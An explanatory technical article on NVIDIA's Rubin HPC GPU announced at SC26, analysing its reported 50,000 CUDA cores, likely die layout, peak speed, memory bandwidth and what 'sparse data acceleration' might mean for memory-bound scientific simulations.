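# NVIDIA's Rubin HPC GPU, announced at Supercomputing 2026

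## What did NVIDIA announce in November 2026?

Rubin HPC is a graphics processing unit (GPU) for scientific simulation, data processing and analytics. NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, announced it on 16 November 2026 at SC26, the main annual supercomputing conference, in Chicago. The company plans to ship it in 2028. HPC stands for high-performance computing, which means using supercomputers for calculations too large for an ordinary computer. Laboratories, weather services and engineering firms use it mostly for simulations. Despite the similar name, Rubin HPC is a different chip from Rubin, a 2026 NVIDIA GPU intended mainly for AI.

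NVIDIA disclosed three hardware features. The chip will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the general-purpose arithmetic units of an NVIDIA GPU. Kampman (2026) reported this number as a record in *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*. The chip will also have what NVIDIA calls sparse data acceleration, meant to keep those cores supplied with scattered data, and the seventh generation of NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. In a company post reproduced by Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*, NVIDIA also promises three times the performance of Blackwell, the previous GPU generation, without naming the task.

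*Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) lists climate, engineering, genomics and finance as the chip's target fields. NVIDIA's case for the chip centered on AI agents, programs that can run simulations on a scientist's behalf. "For agents tackling science and engineering, faster simulation means faster discovery," said Ian Buck, the company's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, in a statement quoted in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026). Buck added that agents use simulations to test ideas and decide what to try next, so a faster chip lets scientists and engineers explore more possibilities. The same day, NVIDIA (2026) introduced Nemotron for Science, a package of AI software for building such agents.

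Attendees were already interested in agents. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, counted at least nine sessions on agentic computing in the main programme and put attendance at more than 23,000, over 40% above the previous year. Lockwood, who works at the data-storage company VAST Data, also found that scientists had begun running coding agents on supercomputers before most computing centres were ready for them.

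### Inside a GPU

GPUs were first built to draw images, which requires running the same short calculation for millions of pixels. A central processing unit (CPU), the chip that runs ordinary programs, has relatively few powerful cores that each work quickly through a long list of different instructions. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. This design also suits weather models, which divide the air into millions of boxes and run the same update on every one.

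An NVIDIA GPU for data centres has two main kinds of arithmetic unit. A CUDA core does one basic operation per tick of the chip's clock, typically multiplying two numbers and adding a third. A Tensor Core multiplies small matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices requires 64 multiplications, which take one CUDA core 64 ticks. The first Tensor Cores, introduced in 2017, did all 64 in one tick, and later ones handle larger matrices.

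AI models mostly do matrix multiplication, so Tensor Cores account for most of a modern GPU's speed on AI. They help much less with programs that sort records or follow irregular links between pieces of data. CUDA cores handle that work, and can also run AI models, but more slowly. A CUDA core count therefore makes more sense as the headline figure for a scientific chip than for an AI chip.

NVIDIA groups CUDA cores and Tensor Cores into blocks of circuitry called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with a small local memory, and repeats these blocks many times across the chip. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) lists 224 SMs and 28,672 CUDA cores for the current Rubin. Rubin also has 896 Tensor Cores, so each SM has 128 CUDA cores and four Tensor Cores. Rubin HPC will have at least 50,000 CUDA cores, which is at least 74% more than Rubin.

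The SMs sit on a die, a single piece of silicon. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, so a larger processor needs several dies joined in one package. Rubin has two dies, each close to that limit, with 336 billion transistors in total, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. Software treats the pair as a single GPU.

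The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the dies in the same package and consists of stacked memory chips with very wide connections to the processor. In *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, Mujtaba described eight sites for these stacks on Rubin. Together the stacks hold up to 288 gigabytes and deliver up to 22 terabytes a second, fast enough for the GPU to read its entire memory in about 13 milliseconds. Even at that rate, the arithmetic units can be left waiting for data. Engineers call a program memory-bound when data delivery, rather than calculation speed, determines how long it takes.

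### Simulations, precision and scattered data

A simulation uses equations to calculate how a system changes over time. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It calculates how every box affects its neighbours over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values. Simulating a century of climate takes millions of these steps. Engineers use similar methods for the air around a wing or the stress in a bridge. Banks generate thousands of random market histories to see how much a portfolio loses in the bad ones. Genomics is closer to data processing than to simulation, since much of it involves comparing DNA fragments with one another or with a reference genome.

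Precision matters in long calculations because rounding errors accumulate. Scientific programs often use FP64, or double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Single precision uses 32 bits and is accurate to about seven. For example, adding one hundred-millionth to 1 a hundred million times should give 2. Double precision gets there to within a tiny error, but single precision stays at 1 because each addition is so small that it is rounded away. AI models can tolerate much less precision. NVIDIA's best-known speed figure for Rubin, 50 petaflops (50 million billion operations a second), applies to a format with four bits per number, which can represent only 16 different values.

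NVIDIA says programs in the four target fields often work the same way. They pull a few scattered values from a huge dataset, do a calculation with them and repeat this an enormous number of times. TechSpot reported the company's view that a GPU's cores often sit idle under this kind of load. NVIDIA's answer is what it calls a "balanced design", in which the chip's capacity to move data grows along with its capacity to calculate.

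Sparse data acceleration is part of that design. In the usual sense, sparse data is data that consists largely of zeros. Deutscher gave the example of a telescope image in which zeros stand for patches of sky without visible stars. A program saves time and memory by storing only the values that are not zero, but it then has to fetch them from irregular places. NVIDIA lists four kinds of routine that the feature will speed up:

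- sparse matrix operations, which are calculations on grids made up mostly of zeros
- stencil computations, which update each point of a grid from the points around it, as the climate model does
- sorting
- reductions, which boil many numbers down to one, such as a total or a maximum

The current Rubin also has sparsity features, but they serve a different purpose. A technical article from NVIDIA describes how Rubin compresses the scores that a language model computes when it compares the words in a text with one another. Rubin keeps two values out of every four in a fixed pattern. Hardware can process this pattern quickly because it is regular, but scientific data is seldom so regular.

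### What an agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that plans a series of steps, calls software tools to carry them out, and acts on the results, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives the example of an agent that researches a company for an investor. The agent queries financial databases, searches news and filings, has a second agent compare the company with its rivals, and combines the results into a recommendation.

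In a laboratory, the tool might be a simulation. An agent looking for a stronger alloy could propose a composition, write the input file, run the calculation, read the result and adjust the composition, many times in a night. NVIDIA uses this to argue for a new chip. It says that agents will propose far more candidate materials, molecules and designs than people could, that each candidate needs a simulation before anyone pays for a physical experiment, and that demand for simulation will therefore rise. This is a forecast about how science will work in 2028, and NVIDIA has a commercial interest in it because it would sell the hardware.

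### Where the chip fits in the Vera Rubin platform

NVIDIA presents Rubin HPC as a new member of the Vera Rubin platform, its family of processors, network chips and the racks that combine them. Before this announcement the platform had seven chips. Two are the Rubin GPU and the Vera CPU, and a third, the Groq 3 LPU, runs AI models that have already been trained. The other four move data: the NVLink 6 switch between GPUs, the ConnectX-9 network adapter, the BlueField-4 processor for networking and storage tasks, and a Spectrum Ethernet switch. NVIDIA sells them in several kinds of rack. The flagship, the NVL72, joins 72 Rubin GPUs for AI work, and other racks are each dedicated to CPUs, Groq chips, storage or network equipment. A smaller unit for scientific computing, the NVL4, has four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs. Rubin HPC seems set to appear in the same arrangement of four GPUs and two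 CPUs. ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026), a Russian report on the announcement, says that NVIDIA describes a node with more than 200,000 CUDA cores, made up of two "superchips" that each have one Vera CPU and two Rubin HPC GPUs.

In November 2026 NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, a separate GPU for simulation, although it had already promoted the existing Rubin for that work. In a June release about supercomputers, it told research centres that one platform could run traditional simulations and AI models side by side, and it pointed to Rubin's native FP64, which is double-precision arithmetic done in dedicated circuits.

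### What NVIDIA did not disclose

The announcement left out most of what a supercomputing centre would need to know before ordering:

- Memory capacity. This limits how large a problem fits on one GPU before the program has to split it across several.
- Memory bandwidth, the rate at which HBM delivers data. For a memory-bound program this figure says more about speed than the number of cores does.
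- FP64 speed. The core count does not supply it, because NVIDIA by custom counts units that work on 32-bit numbers. TechSpot pointed out that the company did not say whether the chip gives more of its silicon to native FP64, at a conference where its rival AMD was promoting a GPU on exactly that strength.
- Power consumption, which decides how many of the chips a building can supply and cool.
- Price.
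- Physical layout, including the number of dies. NVIDIA says only that the cores are "on a single GPU".

NVIDIA also gave no bandwidth for the new NVLink.

NVIDIA has not confirmed how many dies the GPU has. Kampman inferred four from the core count. TechSpot also thought multiple dies were likely, but noted that the picture NVIDIA released does not appear to show a multi-die chip, though a publicity image is weak evidence either way.

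NVIDIA's argument for Rubin HPC is that moving data matters as much as calculating, but the only specification it gave a number for is the core count, which concerns calculating. It did not give the memory bandwidth or the NVLink bandwidth, which would show whether the design is balanced. Companies often hold back such details this far from a launch, sometimes because they have not settled them, and nothing suggests that NVIDIA is hiding a weakness.

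NVIDIA gave a launch year but no month, so the chip could launch anywhere from 13 to 25 months after the announcement. Outside testers don't have the chip, so there are no independent results. The comparison with Blackwell is NVIDIA's own projection.

ServerNews warned that NVIDIA could change its plans for Rubin HPC, as it did after announcing Rubin CPX, a GPU for handling very long AI inputs. NVIDIA has also reportedly scaled back Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin that started out as a four-die design. The figure of 50,000 cores is therefore best read as a design target for 2028.

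## What does a count of 50,000 CUDA cores reveal about the chip?

Rubin HPC must have more silicon than the current Rubin, more CUDA cores in each SM, or both, because two dies like Rubin's can't hold 50,000 cores with the current SM design. NVIDIA has not said which. The count also allows a rough estimate of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, but not of how fast it will run real programs.

### How many SMs would the chip need?

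NVIDIA's technical article on Rubin's architecture gives the number of SMs and Tensor Cores but not CUDA cores, so the total of 28,672 CUDA cores, or 128 per SM, comes from press reports. Deutscher also put the total at over 28,000.

If Rubin HPC keeps 128 cores per SM, it needs at least 391 SMs to pass 50,000. Each of Rubin's two dies has 112 SMs, or 14,336 cores. Three such dies would have 43,008 cores, which is too few. Four would have 57,344, the same as two complete Rubin GPUs.

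Rubin's dies may have some SMs switched off. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's diagram groups the SMs into eight clusters, some with 30 SMs and others with 26. Chipmakers often switch off a few blocks so they can sell dies with small defects, which might explain the difference. But even with 30 SMs in every cluster, two dies would have 30,720 cores and three would have 46,080, both short of 50,000.

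A denser manufacturing process would not make up the difference either. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes Rubin on its N3P process. To reach 391 SMs with two dies of the same size, NVIDIA would have to fit 75% more SMs on each die, but TSMC advertises a density gain of roughly 15% for its next generation, N2. NVIDIA has not said which process Rubin HPC will use.

### Does the count imply four dies?

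At Rubin's density, 391 SMs and the circuits around them would take up about 2,800 square millimetres, more than three times the largest die a chipmaker can print. NVIDIA must therefore mean a single package when it says "on a single GPU", as it does with Rubin.

The arithmetic supports the four-die layout Kampman inferred, as long as the SM stays the same. With four Rubin dies, NVIDIA could switch off one SM in eight, leaving 98 per die, and still have 50,176 cores. That might be why the company announced 50,000 cores rather than 57,000, although it may simply have picked a round number it was sure to beat.

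NVIDIA has planned a GPU like this before. Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, was originally going to have four dies, each close to the maximum size for a single die, and 16 stacks of HBM4E, a faster version of Rubin's memory. If it had used the same dies as Rubin, it would have had up to 57,344 CUDA cores. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) relayed an unofficial report by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that NVIDIA had dropped this version for one with two dies and eight memory stacks. SemiAnalysis attributed the change to "manufacturing execution concerns". Four dies of that size are hard to connect with existing packaging methods, and cooling them along with 16 memory stacks is difficult and expensive.

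If it is right, a four-die Rubin HPC would bring back a design that only months earlier NVIDIA had judged too difficult to make. This is possible, because the company would have until 2028 to solve the packaging problems and could accept slower production, since a scientific chip would presumably sell in much smaller numbers than an AI chip. The four dies could also be smaller than Rubin's, particularly if NVIDIA removed circuits that simulations don't need, and a smaller package would be easier to build.

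The reported number of HBM sites is also some evidence against four dies, in addition to the publicity picture that TechSpot examined. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026), a brief Hungarian news item, says that the chip has eight. Rubin has eight HBM stacks for two dies, and the original Rubin Ultra had 16 for four, so eight sites would suit a two-die chip better. However, a four-die chip could have two stacks per die, and NVIDIA has not confirmed the number of sites.

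### Could NVIDIA have changed the SM?

The other way to reach 50,000 is to put more CUDA cores in each SM. The table shows how many SMs the chip would then need, and how many dies it would need if each die still had room for 112 SMs.

| CUDA cores per SM | SMs needed for 50,000 cores | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (as in Rubin) | 391 | 4 |
| 192 | 261 | 3 |
| 256 | 196 | 2 |

With 256 cores per SM, two dies would be enough, and each would need only 98 SMs, 14 fewer than a Rubin die has. But each SM would be larger unless NVIDIA removed other parts from it.

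The most obvious way to make room for more CUDA cores on a simulation chip would be to give it smaller or fewer Tensor Cores. According to NVIDIA, Rubin's Tensor Cores do twice as much work per clock cycle as Blackwell's, a gain aimed at AI models. NVIDIA has not published how much of an SM the Tensor Cores take up, or how many Rubin HPC will have, so outsiders can't tell whether reducing them would free enough room. It would also hurt scientific computing, because NVIDIA uses Tensor Cores to emulate double-precision arithmetic.

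Extra CUDA cores also need extra control circuitry. In NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, each SM has four schedulers, and each scheduler sends one instruction per clock cycle to a group of 32 cores. To keep 256 cores busy, an SM would need either eight schedulers or schedulers that can send two instructions per cycle. It would also need to supply data to the cores twice as fast.

NVIDIA has doubled the number of CUDA cores per SM before. Its A100 data-centre GPU of 2020 had 64 per SM, and the H100 that followed in 2022 had 128. NVIDIA also doubled the number in its gaming GPUs in 2020, but with less added circuitry. It modified circuits that had handled only whole numbers so that they could also handle fractions, and counted them as CUDA cores. The GeForce RTX 3080 had almost three times as many cores as the RTX 2080, yet NVIDIA advertised it as at most twice as fast. If Rubin HPC reaches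 50,000 cores in a similar way, its performance will increase by less than its core count.

Four dies is the simpler explanation, since NVIDIA could reuse its existing SM. But the count fits a redesigned two-die chip equally well, and the reported trouble with Rubin Ultra gives NVIDIA a reason to prefer two dies.

### How fast could 50,000 cores calculate?

A GPU's peak speed depends on how many cores it has, how much each does per clock tick, and how many ticks there are in a second. Each core's multiplication and addition in a tick count as two operations:

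peak speed = number of cores × 2 × clock rate

NVIDIA lists Rubin at 130 teraflops (130 trillion operations a second) in FP32, or single precision. Dividing by twice the number of cores gives the clock rate that this figure implies:

130 trillion ÷ (28,672 × 2) ≈ 2.27 billion ticks a second, or 2.27 GHz

If Rubin HPC runs at Rubin's clock rate and each core still does two operations per tick, 50,000 cores would reach about 227 teraflops, and 57,344 cores would reach 260. NVIDIA has not said whether Rubin HPC will run at that clock rate.

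The clock rate could well be lower. More cores use more power at a given speed, and designers often slow the clock to keep a large chip within its power and cooling limits. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* predicted that even the current Rubin would draw more than 1,000 watts. At 2 GHz, 50,000 cores would deliver 200 teraflops, but at 1.3 GHz they would be no faster than the current Rubin.

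Core counts are even less useful for comparing chips from different companies. AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU from 2023, has 19,456 "stream processors", about a third fewer than Rubin's number of CUDA cores. But its peak FP32 speed is higher, at 163 teraflops, because each stream processor can do four operations per clock cycle instead of two.

The estimate also leaves out the Tensor Cores. HWCooling cites an NVIDIA figure of 400 teraflops for matrix calculations on Rubin's Tensor Cores, well above what 50,000 CUDA cores would reach at Rubin's clock rate. A program that spends most of its time multiplying matrices might therefore gain little from the extra CUDA cores, and it could run slower on Rubin HPC than on Rubin if NVIDIA has cut back the Tensor Cores to make room for them.

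A program also has to be large enough to use the whole chip. GPUs keep many more calculations in progress than they have cores, so that a core can switch to another calculation while one waits. An SM in NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can have up to 2,048 in progress at once, or about 800,000 across 391 SMs. A simulation on a three-dimensional grid with 100 points along each side has a million points, enough to fill the chip if each point is a separate calculation. A flat grid of 200 by 200 has 40,000, so some cores would be idle.

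### What does "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell" mean?

NVIDIA made its only speed claim for Rubin HPC in the social-media post that Lilly reproduced. As quoted, the post leaves out the task, the precision and the Blackwell model used for comparison. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC, a GPU with More Than 50,000 CUDA Cores* (2026), a summary of the main announcement, says the announcement included no numerical speedup.

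Peak FP32 speed is one possible basis. NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200, a Blackwell system, work out to 80 teraflops per GPU. The estimate of 227 teraflops for Rubin HPC is 2.8 times that. Exactly three times, or 240 teraflops, would require about 52,900 cores at Rubin's clock rate, or 50,000 cores at 2.4 GHz. Either would be consistent with "more than 50,000".

*Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean engineering analysis from valley.town, gives Blackwell 160 SMs, which at 128 cores each makes 20,480 cores. Rubin HPC would have about 2.4 times as many, so a threefold gain in peak speed would also require a faster clock or well over 50,000 cores.

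Memory bandwidth is another possible basis, and it fits about as well. NVIDIA says the current Rubin already has 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth, so Rubin HPC would need only slightly faster memory to reach three times. NVIDIA may also have averaged results from several scientific programs, or picked one that suits the new chip.

It also matters which version of Blackwell NVIDIA used as the baseline, because an earlier comparison of Rubin and Blackwell was unclear on this point. HWCooling calculated that Rubin's AI speed was only 2.5 times the figure NVIDIA had listed for Blackwell, a smaller gain than the company was advertising, and suspected that NVIDIA had compared Rubin, which has two dies, to a version of Blackwell with one. A single-die baseline is unlikely here if the claim refers to peak FP32 speed, because three times the speed of one Blackwell die would be about 120 teraflops,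 less than Rubin already delivers.

A laboratory deciding whether to wait for Rubin HPC would want to compare it with Rubin, which NVIDIA already sells. If "3x" refers to peak FP32 speed, Rubin HPC would be about 1.8 times as fast as Rubin. If it refers to memory bandwidth, the gain over Rubin would be only about 7%.

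## Why do simulations leave a GPU waiting for data, and what could Rubin HPC change?

Many simulations do only one or two calculations on each number they fetch, so memory limits their speed and most of the cores wait for data. Rubin HPC's 50,000 CUDA cores would run such a program little faster than Rubin's 28,672 unless the new GPU also fetches data faster or wastes less of what it fetches. NVIDIA promises better data movement, but it has not explained how sparse data acceleration works.

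### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it moves between memory and the processor. Adding two long lists of double-precision numbers has a very low intensity. For each addition, the GPU reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one, so it does one operation per 24 bytes, or about 0.04 per byte. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices of such numbers has a much higher intensity. It takes two trillion operations, but the two matrices and the result occupy only 2.4 gigabytes. If the GPU moves each of them once, it does about 830 operations per byte.

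In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson, computer scientists at Berkeley, built a simple performance model on this ratio and called it the roofline:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A program's speed is limited by how fast the arithmetic units calculate or how fast memory supplies them with data, whichever is slower. On a graph, this limit rises with arithmetic intensity and then goes flat.

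NVIDIA lists the current Rubin at 33 teraflops of native FP64 and 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. A double-precision program is therefore memory-bound if it does fewer than 33 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 1.7 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory. Adding two lists can reach at most 0.8 teraflops, or 2.4% of the peak. Multiplying the two large matrices could in principle reach all 33 teraflops.

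Extra cores raise a GPU's peak compute rate but not its memory bandwidth. In single precision, a program must do at least 6.8 operations per byte of data it moves to or from memory to keep all of Rubin's CUDA cores busy. On Rubin HPC, that figure would be 11.8 if the chip had 50,000 cores with the same clock rate and bandwidth. Programs below 6.8 would have the same maximum speed on both chips, and programs between the two figures would get only part of the increase.

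### Is Rubin's bandwidth 19.2 or 22 terabytes a second?

NVIDIA gave "up to 22 TB/s" in its July 2026 article on the architecture, but its current specifications list 19.2 TB/s. The lower figure applies to the GPUs that customers are receiving.

Nvidia made the cut in late October. A company representative told the news site Wccftech that the older numbers were preliminary design targets and the final ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) traced the difference to the speed of the memory connections. Each data pin on Rubin's eight HBM stacks was going to carry about 10.75 gigabits a second and now carries 9.375. With 2,048 data pins per stack, the new rate gives a total of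 19.2 terabytes a second.

SemiAnalysis had expected the first shipments to fall short, with bandwidth closer to 20 TB/s. It reported that NVIDIA, trying to catch up with the bandwidth of AMD's MI450, had asked memory makers for pin speeds well above the HBM4 standard, and that the suppliers were struggling to meet the request.

Buyers of the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight of the GPUs, lose more bandwidth. The server's total fell from 176 to 130 terabytes a second, which is about 16 per GPU.

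The cut from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second lowers Rubin's memory bandwidth from 2.8 times Blackwell's to about 2.4 times. If NVIDIA's "3x" claim for Rubin HPC refers to memory bandwidth, the new chip would have about 23.6 terabytes a second, which is 23% more than Rubin delivers now and 7% more than Rubin's original target.

### A sparse matrix times a vector

Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector (a list of numbers) is one of the most common steps in simulation. The matrix records which points of a grid affect which others. Each row stands for one point, and its only nonzero entries are for that point and its neighbours. For a grid of a million points with 27 nonzero entries per row, the full matrix would take up 8 terabytes. Storing only the nonzero entries and their positions takes about 324 megabytes.

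Programs usually store such a matrix in compressed-row form. Here is a small one:

```
5 0 0 2
0 3 0 0
0 0 4 1
7 0 0 6
```

Compressed-row form turns it into three lists:

- the nonzero values, row by row: 5, 2, 3, 4, 1, 7, 6
- the column of each value: 1, 4, 2, 3, 4, 1, 4
- the position in the first list where each row starts: 1, 3, 4, 6

To compute the first result, the program takes the values 5 and 2, looks up their columns, fetches entries 1 and 4 of the vector, and calculates 5 × (entry 1) + 2 × (entry 4). It then does the same for each remaining row.

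Each nonzero costs two operations, a multiplication and an addition. It also costs 12 bytes of memory traffic, because the value takes 8 bytes and its column number 4. The row positions, the results and one complete reading of the vector add less than a byte per nonzero when each row has 27 of them, so a rough estimate can ignore them. The ceiling on Rubin is then:

19.2 terabytes a second × 2 operations ÷ 12 bytes = 3.2 teraflops

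This is about 10% of Rubin's 33 teraflops. Doubling the number of cores, or the native FP64 rate, would not change it.

The estimate assumes that the vector stays in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. If the vector is too large for the cache, the GPU has to fetch its entries from HBM. NVIDIA's GPUs read memory in 32-byte pieces called sectors, each holding four double-precision numbers, so the GPU has to read a whole sector even to get one 8-byte number. When 32 neighbouring threads (the separate calculations that a GPU runs side by side) read 32 consecutive numbers, they need eight sectors and use every byte. If the numbers are scattered, the threads may need 32 sectors and use only a quarter of the data they fetch.

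In the worst case, where every vector entry needs its own sector, each nonzero requires 12 + 32 = 44 bytes of memory traffic. The ceiling falls to about 0.9 teraflops, under 3% of the peak, and more than half of the traffic is data the program did not request. Most real matrices fall between the two cases. On a regular grid, neighbouring rows use many of the same vector entries, so the GPU can often reuse entries already in its cache. An irregular mesh, such as one around an aircraft engine, allows less reuse, particularly if the software has numbered the points in a poor order.

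### Stencils, sorting and reductions

The other three patterns on NVIDIA's list are also short of data, for partly different reasons.

A simple stencil for heat spreading through a solid calculates the new temperature at each point as a weighted sum of the old temperatures at that point and its six nearest neighbours. This takes seven multiplications and six additions. If the cache holds each old value until the GPU has updated every point that depends on it, the GPU reads 8 bytes and writes 8 bytes per point. Without any reuse, it reads seven values and writes one, for a total of 64 bytes per point.

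Reusing data is hard because computer memory is one long line and the grid has three dimensions. In a grid with 1,000 points along each side, a point's neighbours above and below are each a million numbers away, or 8 megabytes. To avoid fetching anything twice, the cache must hold about two full layers, or 16 megabytes. That is manageable for one variable, but a climate model stores several at every point, and ten would need 160 megabytes.

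Reductions, such as summing a list, use each number only once. The program does one addition for every 8-byte number it reads. It reads the numbers in order, so the GPU wastes no bandwidth, but memory bandwidth still keeps the arithmetic rate low. The cores must also combine their partial sums at the end, which adds a further delay. Adding a billion numbers in pairs takes 30 rounds, and nearly every core is idle in the last few.

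The table gives the double-precision ceilings for these cases, using Rubin's 19.2 terabytes a second.

| Calculation | Operations per byte | Ceiling (teraflops) | Share of 33 teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times vector, vector in cache | 0.17 | 3.2 | 10% |
| Sparse matrix times vector, one sector per read | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3% |
| Seven-point stencil, full reuse | 0.81 | 15.6 | 47% |
| Seven-point stencil, no reuse | 0.20 | 3.9 | 12% |
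| Sum of a list | 0.13 | 2.4 | 7% |

Sorting is missing from the table because it involves no floating-point arithmetic. GPUs often sort in passes, each of which distributes the values into 256 bins according to eight of their bits, so 64-bit values take eight passes. For a billion values, each pass reads 8 gigabytes and writes 8 gigabytes, so the whole sort moves 128 gigabytes and needs at least 6.7 milliseconds on Rubin. This limit is hard to reach because the writes go to many different places in memory. Genomics software sorts DNA fragments by position in the genome, and particle simulations sort particles so that neighbours in space are also neighbours in memory.

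AI can be memory-bound too. In its article on Rubin, NVIDIA calls the phase in which a language model generates its answer "fundamentally memory subsystem bound", since the GPU has to read the model's weights again for every word or part of a word. But the weights are stored in long, continuous blocks, so the GPU uses nearly all the data it fetches. More bandwidth helps both AI and scientific programs, but better handling of scattered reads helps mainly scientific ones, so NVIDIA had less reason to build it into a chip for AI.

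### What supercomputers achieve in practice

The High Performance Conjugate Gradients benchmark (HPCG) shows how large the gap is on real machines. Jack Dongarra, Michael Heroux and Piotr Luszczek designed it as a counterweight to the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, which Dongarra helped create. The TOP500 has each machine solve a dense system of equations, which is mostly matrix multiplication and suits machines with a high peak speed. HPCG solves a sparse system based on a three-dimensional grid in which each point is linked to its 26 nearest neighbours. It starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Each round multiplies the sparse matrix by a vector, smooths out errors on the grid, adds vectors together and computes several sums, so the work resembles that of many engineering codes.

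On the June 2025 HPCG list, El Capitan came first with 17.4 petaflops, 0.6% of its theoretical peak of 2,746 petaflops. Frontier reached 0.7% of its peak. Fugaku, a 2020 supercomputer without GPUs, has only a fifth of El Capitan's peak but came second with 16 petaflops, 3.0% of its own peak.

The roofline explains most of this. Fugaku's processors can move about 0.30 bytes for each double-precision operation they can do, and El Capitan's about 0.09. At one operation per six bytes, as in the sparse-matrix example, Fugaku could reach at most 5% of its peak and El Capitan 1.4%. Both machines reached roughly half of those limits, because the benchmark also has steps in which processors wait for one another.

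Rubin can move 0.58 bytes per native double-precision operation, so it should reach a higher percentage of its peak than either. This is partly because its FP64 peak is modest, and lowering a chip's peak raises the percentage even if the chip runs HPCG no faster. A laboratory would do better to compare HPCG results in petaflops, or in petaflops per watt.

HPCG would also be an incomplete test of Rubin HPC. HPCG uses a regular grid, so its vector reads are fairly orderly and a good cache can serve most of them. A chip that was much better at scattered reads might show only a small gain on HPCG but a large one on an irregular mesh.

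### What would make the design "balanced"?

NVIDIA has not said what ratio of data movement to computing power makes its design "balanced", but its figures for earlier chips provide a baseline for Rubin HPC.

Blackwell can move about 0.10 bytes from memory for each single-precision operation, and Rubin about 0.15. NVIDIA has already improved this ratio once, in a chip built for AI. If Rubin HPC has 50,000 cores at Rubin's clock rate, it would need about 33.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth to keep Rubin's ratio. With 22 terabytes a second, its ratio would fall back to Blackwell's.

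Whether 33.5 terabytes a second is realistic depends on how many memory stacks the package has. With 16 stacks, each pin would need to carry about 8.2 gigabits a second, slower than in the current Rubin. With eight, the number HardverFokusz.hu reported, each pin would need to carry about 16.4, or 74% more than Rubin's memory makers have managed in volume production. Memory will get faster by 2028, but NVIDIA missed its target for Rubin's memory speed by 13%, even though that target required a much smaller increase.

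A lower figure would not by itself disprove the claim, because data movement also includes traffic inside the chip, between the caches and the SMs, and traffic between GPUs over NVLink. The chip could also do more with the same bandwidth if it wasted fewer of the bytes it fetched. In the worst case of the sparse-matrix example, using every byte cuts the traffic per nonzero from 44 bytes to 20. This raises the ceiling from 0.9 to 1.9 teraflops, a factor of 2.2, which is a larger gain than a 74% increase in bandwidth would give.

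### What "sparse" means here

Reporters have interpreted "sparse data acceleration" differently. Deutscher took "sparse data" to mean data full of zeros, the textbook sense, while Peddie described the feature as hardware that speeds up access to scattered data.

Both readings fit sparse matrices, because leaving out the zeros makes the remaining reads irregular. The scattered-access reading fits the rest of NVIDIA's list better. Hardware that only skipped zeros would not help with sorting or stencils, since a list of names has no zeros to skip, and neither does a grid of air temperatures.

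It does not fit perfectly either, because stencils read memory in a regular pattern and a sum reads it sequentially. All four routines do little arithmetic per byte, however, so NVIDIA may be using "sparse data acceleration" as a collective name for several improvements to the memory system, only some of which concern scattered data.

The feature is unlikely to be the sparsity that NVIDIA already advertises for AI. Rubin uses that method, known as 2:4 structured sparsity, to compress a language model's word-comparison scores in a fixed two-out-of-four pattern. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA said at the Hot Chips 2026 conference that this makes the later steps of the calculation about twice as fast. To show that quality does not suffer, NVIDIA presented two nearly identical AI-generated portraits, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". The method also affects Rubin's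 headline numbers, since NVIDIA marks the 50 petaflops for running AI models as a sparse figure, while the 35 petaflops for training them is a dense one.

A language model can drop the weaker half of its scores and still give a good answer, but dropping half of a simulation's coefficients would change the equations it solves. The fixed 2:4 pattern is also far too dense for scientific simulations. In a matrix with a million columns and 27 nonzeros per row, it would still reserve 500,000 places in every row.

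### How sparse data acceleration might work

NVIDIA has not described the mechanism. Decades of computer architecture research on the problem offer several candidates. Rubin HPC could use one of them, a combination, or something else.

**Hardware gather** uses a dedicated unit that takes a list of addresses, collects the scattered values and delivers them to the cores as one compact block. Researchers at the University of Utah proposed a memory controller of this kind, called Impulse, in 1999. Google's TPU v4 AI chip applies a related idea in units called SparseCores, which fetch scattered rows from the large tables used by recommendation systems. Google reported that SparseCores made these models five to seven times faster while taking up about 5% of the chip.

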